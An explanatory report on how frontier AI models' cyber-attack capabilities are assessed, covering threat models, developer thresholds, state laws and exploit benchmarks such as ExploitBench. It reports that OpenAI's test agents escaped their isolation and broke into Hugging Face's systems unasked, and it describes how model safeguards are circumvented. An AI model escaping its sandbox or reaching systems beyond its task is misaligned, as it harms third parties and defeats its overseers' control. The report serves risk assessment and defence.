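# Assessing what a frontier AI model could do to government and private-sector software and hardware

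## What is assessed, and why shared software and hardware matter

A cyber capability assessment of a frontier AI model tries to find out what people could do with the model to the computers that governments and companies rely on. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best ones can now find security flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. This skill is dual use, meaning it serves both attack and defence. A hospital's security team can look for flaws in the hospital's systems with the same model a criminal would use.

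Developers use these assessments to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions. Governments use them to decide which models to examine more closely and which systems to repair first. Both want to know about harm, but they can test only the model in a laboratory. Harm also depends on who obtains the model, which systems they attack, and how quickly someone repairs those systems.

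### From flaw to repair

The engineers at an imaginary small-town water utility sometimes work from home, so the utility has a gateway, a device at the edge of its network that checks a password before letting them in. A mistake in the gateway's software lets requests of a certain odd form skip the password check. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. It is also a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it, because the maker has had zero days to prepare a repair.

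To break in through the flaw, someone has to work out exactly which request to send, and usually writes a small program, called an exploit, to send it reliably. Depending on the flaw, going from vulnerability to exploit can take minutes or months of skilled work, so evaluators often test the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them.

An attacker with the exploit is now inside the network. The office computers hold billing records, which the attacker can steal or lock. The operational technology sits deeper in the network. These computers control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves, and an attacker who reaches them might be able to stop the water supply.

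Suppose a researcher then reports the flaw and the maker writes a patch, a change that removes it. The flaw is in the gateway's firmware, the low-level software built into a device, so an engineer has to load a new version and restart the gateway when nobody needs it. Until then, the utility is still exposed, and may be more exposed than before, because an attacker can compare the old and new firmware to see what the maker changed.

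### The layers

The gateway is one of several layers that an assessment may cover. The layers differ most in who must act before a fix reaches the people at risk.

| Layer | At the water utility | Who has to act on a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Billing program, email, web browser | The program's maker, then each customer who installs the update |
| Operating systems | Windows or Linux on the office computers | The maker, then the utility, usually with a restart |
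| Open-source libraries | A free component inside the billing program | The library's maintainers, then every maker that built it into a product, then the customers |
| Cloud services | Rented servers that hold customer accounts | The cloud provider, for all its customers at once |
| Network equipment | The gateway, routers, firewalls | The manufacturer, then the utility, by a firmware update |
| Chips | The processors in every machine | The chip maker, sometimes through firmware; some flaws go away only with new hardware |
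| Industrial controllers | The computers that run pumps and valves | The manufacturer, then the utility, often during a planned shutdown |

A model's score on one layer is a poor predictor of its ability on another. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source library, but a tester may have to buy an industrial controller and extract its firmware before reading any code.

### One flaw, many owners

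A ministry and a bank run largely the same operating systems, browsers, routers and software libraries, so a flaw in one of these products exposes both. Public services also depend on operators outside central government, many of them private and many small. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes it policy to harden government and private systems together, and lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with defensive tools. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies similar weak points: the open-source community, small and medium-sized businesses, and the old control systems at water and electricity companies.

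Small operators have had some protection because they are unattractive targets. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) argued that skilled attackers may not have found them worth the effort, and that this will probably change as attackers automate more of the work. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

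Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j library that became public in December 2021, shows how many programs one shared component can affect. Log4j is free and records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers had built it into thousands of other software packages. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a contributed feature. As a side effect, anyone who could get a specially written line of text into a program's log could make the machine fetch and run code of their choosing, and nobody fixed this for eight years.

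The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied major incidents, traced the events in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021, and Apache's volunteers added a fix to the project's public code on 5 December. On 9 December, before the fix was ready for general use, a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of a working exploit on the messaging service WeChat. Apache rushed out the fix the next day. The Board considered it a reasonable hypothesis that the company or someone connected with it had discovered the flaw by studying the unfinished fix, but could not verify this.

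Attackers and researchers began scanning for vulnerable machines within two hours of publication. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw 400 attempts a second. US government analysts rated the flaw 10.0, the top of the standard severity scale, and officials estimated that it left hundreds of millions of devices exposed, according to CBS News.

Defenders had the most trouble finding where Log4j was in use. There was no list of the products that contained it, so each organisation had to search its own systems and ask its suppliers. Researchers found four more flaws in the library before the end of December, and people who had just patched had to patch again. One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly sixteen years of full-time work for one person.

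As of July 2022, the Board knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or government. Exploitation overall was also lower than many experts had predicted. The Board was careful about this finding because nobody keeps an authoritative count and many organisations do not collect the information. It also expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Still, the flaw had the highest possible severity score and was very easy to exploit, but it did less damage than its score would lead one to expect. A model's test score can similarly overstate the harm that follows from its release.

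### The chain from model to harm

People found and exploited Log4Shell without a frontier model. For a model to make such an episode more likely or more severe, five conditions must be met, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

1. The model has the ability. It can find a vulnerability, write an exploit, or carry an attack through many steps. Controlled tasks, attacks on simulated networks and tests on real devices measure this.
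2. Someone who means harm can obtain that ability. Attempts to get round a model's restrictions bear on this, and so do comparisons between models that stay on a company's servers and models that anyone can download.
3. The model adds to what that person could already do. Comparisons with human experts give a rough idea. Trials in which people attempt the same task with and without a model measure it directly.
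4. The attack succeeds against a system that somebody is defending. Records of real attacks are the most direct evidence, and trials of defensive tools show how much harder defenders can make it.
5. The damage spreads beyond the first victim. Incident records help here too, along with risk models that put numbers on losses.

A threat model sets out the whole chain in advance, stating who attacks what, by which steps and with what result. Case reports show how a developer or government weighed the links together when making a decision. Capability thresholds are the levels of ability at which a developer or government requires extra safeguards or review, and they mainly concern the first link.

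A model's score on a cyber test depends partly on the software around it. A language model by itself produces text. To attack a network, it has to work as an agent, which means running commands, reading the results and trying again. The software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports the scaffold's effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The institute's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text budget that an unoptimised one needed. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators put too little effort into bringing out its full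 ability. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, and a result is hard to interpret without a description of it.

Access depends first on safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, input and output filters, monitoring, and limits on who may use it. These slow attackers down more on some models and topics than on others. UK AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, but for requests about biological misuse this took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute often found safeguards in other areas much easier to break.

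Safeguards offer little protection on an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer publishes, because anyone can run a copy privately and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. When an open-weight model refused a task, the testers simply asked again. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. But the comparison did not establish that open models would soon match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Defenders can use this lag to prepare, but a few months is not long for an organisation that patches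 its controllers once a year.

Evaluators often test with safeguards off, mainly to separate what a model can do from what its users can access. A model that refuses a task scores zero even if it could have done the work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) versions with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. The resulting score measures what someone could do after defeating the safeguards, or with an equally capable open-weight model, so it overstates what an ordinary customer can do on the day of release. Testing without safeguards also carries a risk. Anthropic reported incidents in which its Claude models misbehaved while instructed to conduct a cyberattack, and noted that its production safeguards would have added a layer of defence that was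 missing.

The third link is marginal risk. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional methods of attack. Log4Shell, for example, was so easy to exploit that a model's help would have added little. But the flaw was harder to find. It had been in public code since 2013, and a model that spotted it in 2015 would have given its user something no one else had. The paper divides an attack into seven steps, from scouting the target to achieving the final aim, and grades the evidence of AI's effect on each, from no demonstrated effect, through research papers and early real cases, to large-scale use. In 2025 it found that most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research settings. That finding is dated, but the grading is still useful because a model can add a great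 deal at one step and nothing at the next.

AI can help attackers without giving them sophisticated abilities. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who in February 2026 used commercial AI services and credentials stolen in earlier incidents to run a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords. The campaign as described depended on poor basic security, which a test of zero-day discovery would not have measured.

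Success in a test environment also does not establish the fourth link. UK AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders and do not penalize an attacking model for setting off alarms. On a real network, defenders who see those alarms may cut off an intruder's access within an hour.

### Who does the assessing

Developers test their own models first. They have the fullest access and the most time, but they also have a product to sell, which is one reason governments want to run their own tests.

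AISI dates from 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its trends report. It publishes many of its results but withholds the details of high-risk tasks. CAISI, its American counterpart, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not seen, NIST reported. (The centre is apparently also the "CAISSI" of FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).)

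It is less clear how freely CAISI may report its findings. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. Any such order cannot have been a complete ban, because the following month AISI and CAISI jointly published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights. One of the tests they used, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a known vulnerability.

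The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cyber agency, took on a central role in 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models are covered frontier models, the government's term for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The tests behind the decision are classified. In Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to every model on the market. By then, the White House had told developers that the voluntary testing programme would leave out open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, also reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

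The remaining evaluators are private. Irregular is a security company that tests models for their developers. Consultancies have entered the field too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks models on what the firm calls a Cyber Weapon Index, and argues that testing a model without its scaffold and tools understates the risk. AISI's scaffold measurements support that point. Booz Allen sells cyber services, and the paper also urges the United States to speed up its work on AI for cyber attack and defence.

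## Threat models and thresholds: what counts as a risk

These evaluators all need a threat model, which describes the attacks that worry them, before they can choose a sensible test. Developers and legislators then have to decide how much ability, or how much harm, is enough to require action. Their answers differ more than their similar vocabulary suggests.

### Building a threat model

A threat model usually begins with an actor. A novice, a criminal group and a state intelligence service differ in skill, money, patience and goals. The analyst then chooses a target, sets out the stages of an attack on it, looks for the stage that currently holds the actor back, and works out the harm a successful attack would cause.

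Analysts usually take the stages of an attack from an existing framework. Many use the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which has seven stages: scouting the target, preparing malicious code, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing a foothold, controlling that foothold remotely, and carrying out the attacker's goal. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques seen in real attacks, is more detailed.

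Suppose the target is again the small-town water utility, and the actor is a criminal group with ordinary skills that wants money. The group could lock the billing records and demand a ransom, or go further and stop the pumps. The invented figures below show how many working days the group might spend on each stage, with ordinary tools and with a capable model.

| Stage | Ransom, ordinary tools | Ransom, with a model | Pumps, ordinary tools | Pumps, with a model |
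|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about the utility | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Find and exploit a way in | 60 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Spread through the office network | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Lock the billing records | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| Reach and understand the pump controls | – | – | 90 | 80 |
| Stop the pumps | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 75 | 12 | 170 | 98 |

Breaking in takes up most of the ransom attack, so a model that is good at exploiting flaws cuts the total by 84%. The same model cuts the total for the attack on the pumps by only 42%, because the group still has to learn how the pumps work. An evaluator worried about ransom would therefore test whether a model can break into network gateways, and one worried about the water supply would test the model's knowledge of industrial controllers.

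With these totals, small operators may also no longer be safe just because they are unattractive targets. If a ransom from this utility would cover 30 days' wages, the attack would have lost money when it took 75 days of work but would be very profitable at 12.

The answer depends on the actor. An intelligence service may already hold a working exploit for the gateway, so it would gain little from a faster way in. But it may lack the staff to enter three hundred utilities in the same week, and a model that runs in many copies could help with that. For a novice, who would probably give up at the gateway, probability is a better measure than days. If an attack has four independent stages, and the novice has a 1% chance at one of them and a 50% chance at each of the others, the attack succeeds about once in 800 tries. Raising the hard stage from 1% to 50% multiplies that rate by fifty, while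 raising one of the easier stages from 50% to 100% only doubles it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends starting instead with the worst plausible outcomes, guided by past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017. It also recommends that developers write down their assumptions about the attacker's tools, skill and resources. In the water example, the assumption about skill matters a lot, because a group that recruited a former pump engineer would need far fewer than 90 days for the controls.

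### Measuring the cost a model removes

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an evaluation around this kind of reasoning. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. They added public records of major incidents and advice from security experts. From this material they picked attack types that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. They ended up with phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, slipping commands into a website's database, and zero-day attacks. (The paper counts seven types but lists these six.)

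For each type, the method has evaluators work out how much time, labour and knowledge each stage takes a human attacker, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. A stage that is demanding on these measures is a bottleneck, which slows the attacker and gives the defender the best chance to intervene. Evaluators then design tests for the bottlenecks, measure how much the model reduces these demands, and combine the reductions into a single score, which can give more weight to common or serious attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to how economists measure inflation, by tracking the price of a representative basket of goods.

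Assessors can judge a model's risk by how much time, skill and money it saves attackers, because the stages that demand the most of these have kept advanced attacks in the hands of skilled, well-funded groups. Finding a zero-day can take a specialist months. A model that does most of that work changes who can attempt the attack, while one that saves an expert ten minutes of scripting probably changes very little. This measure is also more useful to defenders than a test score. A hospital cannot learn what to fix from a model's high score on a code-analysis puzzle, but if a model sharply reduces the time, skill or money needed for one stage of an attack, the hospital can see where attackers are likely to get through more often.

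The published results fall short of this aim. The team tested an early Gemini 2.0 model on 50 new challenges, and it solved 12. They also charted where costs might fall, but did not estimate the savings in hours or dollars. The model is long out of date, and so is their conclusion that it could not significantly help with high-impact attacks.

People who misused earlier models asked for help with things those models could do, so choosing attacks based on their requests will underrate attacks that became practical only later. The researchers partly allowed for this by including attacks they expected in future and planning to update the set.

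They also found that evaluators concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws and neglected the later work of staying hidden and keeping access. This is still partly true, since UK AISI does not yet penalise a model for setting off alarms in its simulated networks.

### The developers' thresholds

A threat model describes a danger but doesn't set the threshold at which a developer must act. The Frontier Model Forum describes four ways to set one. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. The likelihood and size of the harm would be the most direct measure, but estimates of future harm are unreliable. A detailed scenario ties the AI model to a real outcome but is hard to define and test. Most developers have settled on the fourth option, the AI model's abilities, as a compromise.

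Two abilities come up in most Forum members' policies: significantly helping people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and completing an attack from start to finish without human involvement. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a turning point. The Forum's members are AI developers, so this is a consensus among the companies the thresholds apply to.

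The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's wording as the Forum recorded it in January 2026.

| Threshold | Version | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | 2, April 2025 | Removes a bottleneck to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Safeguards before release |
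| OpenAI, Critical | 2, April 2025 | With no human help, builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | 3.1, April 2026 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A written safety case and internal approval before outside release, and stronger protection of the model's weights |
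| Anthropic, cyber operations | Wording of January 2026, since superseded | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits | Investigation and testing, with no fixed level of safeguards |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, introducing version 3.0 in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and published risk reports. The January wording shows how Anthropic described the danger, but it is not the company's current rule.

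OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do to a target, which an evaluator can test fairly directly. Someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened", and the Frontier Model Forum found little agreement among developers on what good security involves. Google defines its threshold by added harm, which is closer to what people care about, but it then needs a further argument to link test results to consequences.

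When OpenAI published the current version of its Preparedness Framework, a commentary called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised both levels. It said that High seemed vague and that its emphasis on automation could miss a model that made human attackers far more effective without replacing them. It also said that Critical seemed extremely high, but a model reached that level within seventeen months. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level.

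OpenAI had tightened its security at the earlier date, without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. Google builds in a similar margin with "alert thresholds", which are meant to be reached before a model reaches the level itself. By mid-August OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Apart from any incident, it had a practical reason to do so. Critical is the top of the scale, so it can no longer be used to distinguish Astra from a much stronger successor.

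Reflection, a company that publishes the weights of its models, bases its safety assessment of Beam on two harmful outcomes (Reflection Team, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The first is an attack on critical infrastructure serious enough to kill or injure people, cause catastrophic economic losses or badly disrupt essential services. The second is a "broader erosion of the defensive equilibrium", in which the model gives attackers in general a significant advantage, perhaps through ordinary security work such as taking software apart to see how it works.

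Reflection rated Beam's effect on cyber risk as Limited, meaning that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or materially increase the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The main evidence was 50 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must retrieve a hidden string from a deliberately flawed system. These tasks are only loosely related to the first harm, and they provide little evidence about the second because no defender takes part. Reflection assessed the second harm through a broader judgement that Beam adds little to existing tools and that open release helps defenders.

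### What the laws count

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Only certain incidents qualify, including a cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

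The last condition leaves out a lot. The law counts a model that gives a person expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it has no matching clause for cyberattacks. On a plain reading, a criminal group that directed a model step by step could black out a city without meeting the cyber part of the definition. Espionage can also fall outside it, because a spy may copy a ministry's files without damaging anything. It is also unclear how much of the cost of an outage counts as damage to property, and a federal department's 33,000 hours of work on Log4Shell might not count.

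New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Apart from harm involving weapons, it also covered only acts that a model carried out without meaningful human intervention and that would be crimes if a person committed them. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to revise it along the lines of California's law, so summaries that give the figure of 100 describe the earlier text.

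The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must assess the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems. The Code sets no threshold for this risk in casualties or money. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses much the same definition of the risk and lists two ways a model could enable such attacks: significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve.

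This covers the criminal group that California leaves out, but it is vague because each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The word "sophisticated" also leaves a gap. GAO described a widespread but crude campaign against devices with weak passwords, and a developer could argue that helping with it did not count.

A week without water in a small town shows how differently these texts work. If people directed the attack, nobody died and the losses came to $20 million, it would miss California's definition on every count. Under the European code, the developer would still have to consider whether its model made such attacks easier. (The US government's threshold for a covered frontier model cannot join the comparison, because the tests behind it are classified.)

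### Compared with what

Suppose the criminals need 60 days to get into the utility with search engines and ordinary hacking tools, 6 days with the best open-weight model, and 5 days with a new model that a company wants to release. The new model saves them 55 days compared with search engines and ordinary tools, or one day compared with the open-weight model. Both figures are correct, so a developer could use the first to justify strict safeguards or the second to justify almost none.

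Developers measure added risk against different baselines. In the Frontier Model Forum's table, Amazon measures uplift against other publicly available research and tools, while Reflection uses released open models and frontier models without robust safeguards. Google defines its threshold by the harm added relative to a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. SB 53 also sets a baseline, excluding information a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion on the grounds that a competitor's model gives similar information.

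The argument for comparing a new model with existing ones is practical. If criminals can already download a model that does the job in 6 days, withholding one that does it in 5 protects almost nobody, and defenders lose a useful tool. But the baseline moves with each release. If five open-weight models came out in a row, each slightly better than the last but not materially different from it, every one could earn a Limited rating while the time needed for the attack fell from 60 days to 5. Two companies planning similar releases could also each justify their own by pointing to the other's.

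Thresholds based on absolute ability, like OpenAI's Critical level, avoid this drift because competitors' releases do not affect whether a model meets them. They are also easier to test, but they can require burdensome precautions for an ability that has become common.

The right baseline for measuring risk seems to depend on who is deciding. A company that controls one release needs to know the marginal risk, meaning how much that release adds. A government or a hospital deciding how much to spend on defence faces all the models at once, so the total change in risk since before generative AI is a better guide. An assessment that gives only the marginal risk is of little use to the hospital, so developers would do well to publish both figures.

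Uplift is also harder to measure than ability, so evaluators often measure ability instead. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat uplift and autonomy as separate routes to harm, but they measure uplift by having models solve capture-the-flag tasks alone. Because no person receives help in such a test, the score shows only that the model has skills an attacker might want. This is weaker evidence of uplift than a trial with human participants would provide.

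Most developers' frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they generally have no threshold for highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these may be capable of the greatest harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its Critical level includes helping an expert, well-resourced actor develop new strategies against hardened targets. A model that doubled what an intelligence service gets done in a year, without making novices more capable, would therefore cross few thresholds.

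### One catastrophe or many small attacks

California's definition requires a single incident. One attack costing $1.1 billion could meet it, but two thousand ransom attacks costing $1 million each, or $2 billion in total, would not. Whether the single-incident requirement is sensible depends on how attacks that use AI are likely to develop.

People who focus on catastrophe can argue that insurance, police work and better passwords already deal with ordinary cybercrime, however imperfectly, and that a society recovers more easily from many small losses than from the failure of a power grid. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that small-scale misuse will probably come first, that people will notice it, and that a developer that serves the model from its own computers can then withdraw it.

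This is less reassuring than it seems. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released. The first visible misuse could also be large, because many systems share the same software. A model that found another flaw like Log4Shell could give its user access to a vast number of machines before anyone else knew about the flaw. Small attacks can also do lasting damage by using up the time of the people who repair systems. A utility with one part-time engineer can deal with one intrusion a year but perhaps not one a month.

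Two of the developers' definitions allow for harm from many small attacks. Reflection's second harm, the erosion of the defensive equilibrium, does not require a single disaster. Meta has a separate threshold for widespread economic damage from fraud and scams carried out at scale. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question whether to define uplift by how much a model helps a whole population of novices or one actor attempting a large attack. The two definitions call for different evidence. A test of the hardest exploit a model can build helps assess the risk of a large attack. For many small attacks, an evaluator would want to know the price per attempt, how often the cheap attempts work, and how many badly defended targets there are.

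### Harm without a malicious user

The attacker can also be an AI agent itself, rather than a person using one. In OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations in 2026, agents running with reduced safeguards bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

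An autonomous attack can be intended. Liu and colleagues use autonomy for a case in which a malicious user sets the goal and the model does the rest. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had a legitimate task and went outside its limits. A threat model for the second kind of case has no criminal whose motive can be studied. The target is whatever lies between the agent and its task, and the harm depends on what the agent can reach. Lack of skill held the criminal group back, but a skilled agent may be held back only by the permissions and barriers around it.

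The distinction affects which safeguards work. Training a model to refuse criminals and checking customers' identities do little about an agent that its own developer has put to work. Isolated test environments, limited network access and monitoring do more, and OpenAI used these, among other steps, when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

Existing definitions inconsistently divide cyber risk between misuse by people and action by the model itself. Google puts its cyber threshold under misuse and covers models that might undermine human control under a separate heading with its own levels. By contrast, SB 53's cyber clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, and another clause covers models that evade the control of their developer or user. A threshold based only on ability, such as OpenAI's Critical level, applies whether the danger comes from the user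 or the agent. But neither such a threshold nor a capability test can show how likely an agent is to attack something nobody asked it to attack.

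## Controlled tests of finding and exploiting software flaws

Most published evidence about models' cyber abilities comes from controlled tests. An evaluator gives the model a piece of software and a goal, then counts how often it succeeds. The tests range from the simplest, where the evaluator already knows the flaw because someone planted it or found it earlier, to the most open-ended, where nobody knows whether there is a flaw.

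### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a small program or website built with a flaw and a secret string, the flag, that can be read only by exploiting that flaw. For example, the flag might be in a file on a server whose login page mishandles certain input. The model gets the server's address and some ordinary security tools, and passes if it submits the right string. A computer can score this instantly, and guessing the flag is practically impossible, but a model that does nine-tenths of the work gets the same zero as one that makes no progress.

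UK AISI sorts its 96 tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. In the 70-task subset it uses for comparisons over time, 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need up to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. The tasks cover skills such as breaking weak encryption, attacking websites, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

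Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute averaged results over five attempts per task and allowed up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, on each attempt. The 73% figure is rough because the suite has so few expert tasks that one or two can change it by many points, but that could hardly explain a rise from zero.

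Irregular tests models on its own private tasks. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best models scored near zero on the hard tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by the end of that autumn. More recently, in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's Astra averaged 100% on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

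### Reproducing a flaw and building an exploit

Capture-the-flag exercises usually use small programs written for the purpose. Other tests use flaws that people have already found and fixed in real software. The largest early one was *CyberGym* (2025), from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The model gets a written description of a flaw and the code that contains it, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw, usually crashing the program. In 2025 the best combinations of model and scaffold succeeded about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 83% on a single attempt. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), also requires the model to find the flaw and write the patch, and covers 920 flaws in 139 projects.

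An input that crashes a program proves that the flaw is real and that an attacker can reach it, but it doesn't give the attacker control. An intruder who could only crash the water utility's gateway would lock the engineers out for a while but would still be outside the network.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, set out to measure the distance between the crash and control. They took 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. V8 is a hard target because Google has surrounded it with defences, including a sandbox, a barrier that keeps a misbehaving page away from the rest of the program's memory. Lee and Brumley left those defences on and divided the work of exploitation into 16 graded steps, in five tiers:

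1. Run the flawed lines of code.
2. Make the flaw do something visible, such as crash the program.
3. Read and change memory inside the sandbox.
4. Read and change memory outside it.
5. Take over the program and run any code the attacker likes.

The model receives the vulnerable version, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw. It then has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one tool call. A program grades the results. For instance, to test whether the model can read memory outside the sandbox, the program puts a random number there and checks whether the model's code returns it. The program repeats such checks with the memory rearranged, so that an address copied from an earlier run fails.

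The model sees the patch, so it is in much the same position as an attacker who compares old and new firmware after a maker has published a fix. A high score therefore indicates a risk to anyone who patches slowly, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have found the flaw without the patch.

Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models and Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. The public models reached the flawed code on nearly every task and often caused a crash. Only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got past the sandbox, and it did so on only one flaw. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. A test that measured progress only as far as a crash would have made the models look much more alike.

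One of the model's exploits surprised Lee, who had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for that flaw, and had dismissed it as too complex. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that the known exploits for the flaw worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one try before somebody notices.

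Cheng and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, a set of 898 past flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other open-source projects. Each attempt had a two-hour limit, and the testers switched off some of the usual defences. The model captured the flag on 226 tasks, using the flaw named in the task on 157 of them and getting in some other way on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, captured the flag on 36 tasks and used the named flaw on 15 of them. The lower count is better for judging whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but the higher one seems more apt for judging risk, since an attacker who gets in another way has still broken into the system.

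ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate steps, so a model's percentage score can be higher than the share of exploits it completed. In July 2026, NIST reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing any of the 41 exploits, while the leading American models completed 20 on average.

### Searching for unknown flaws

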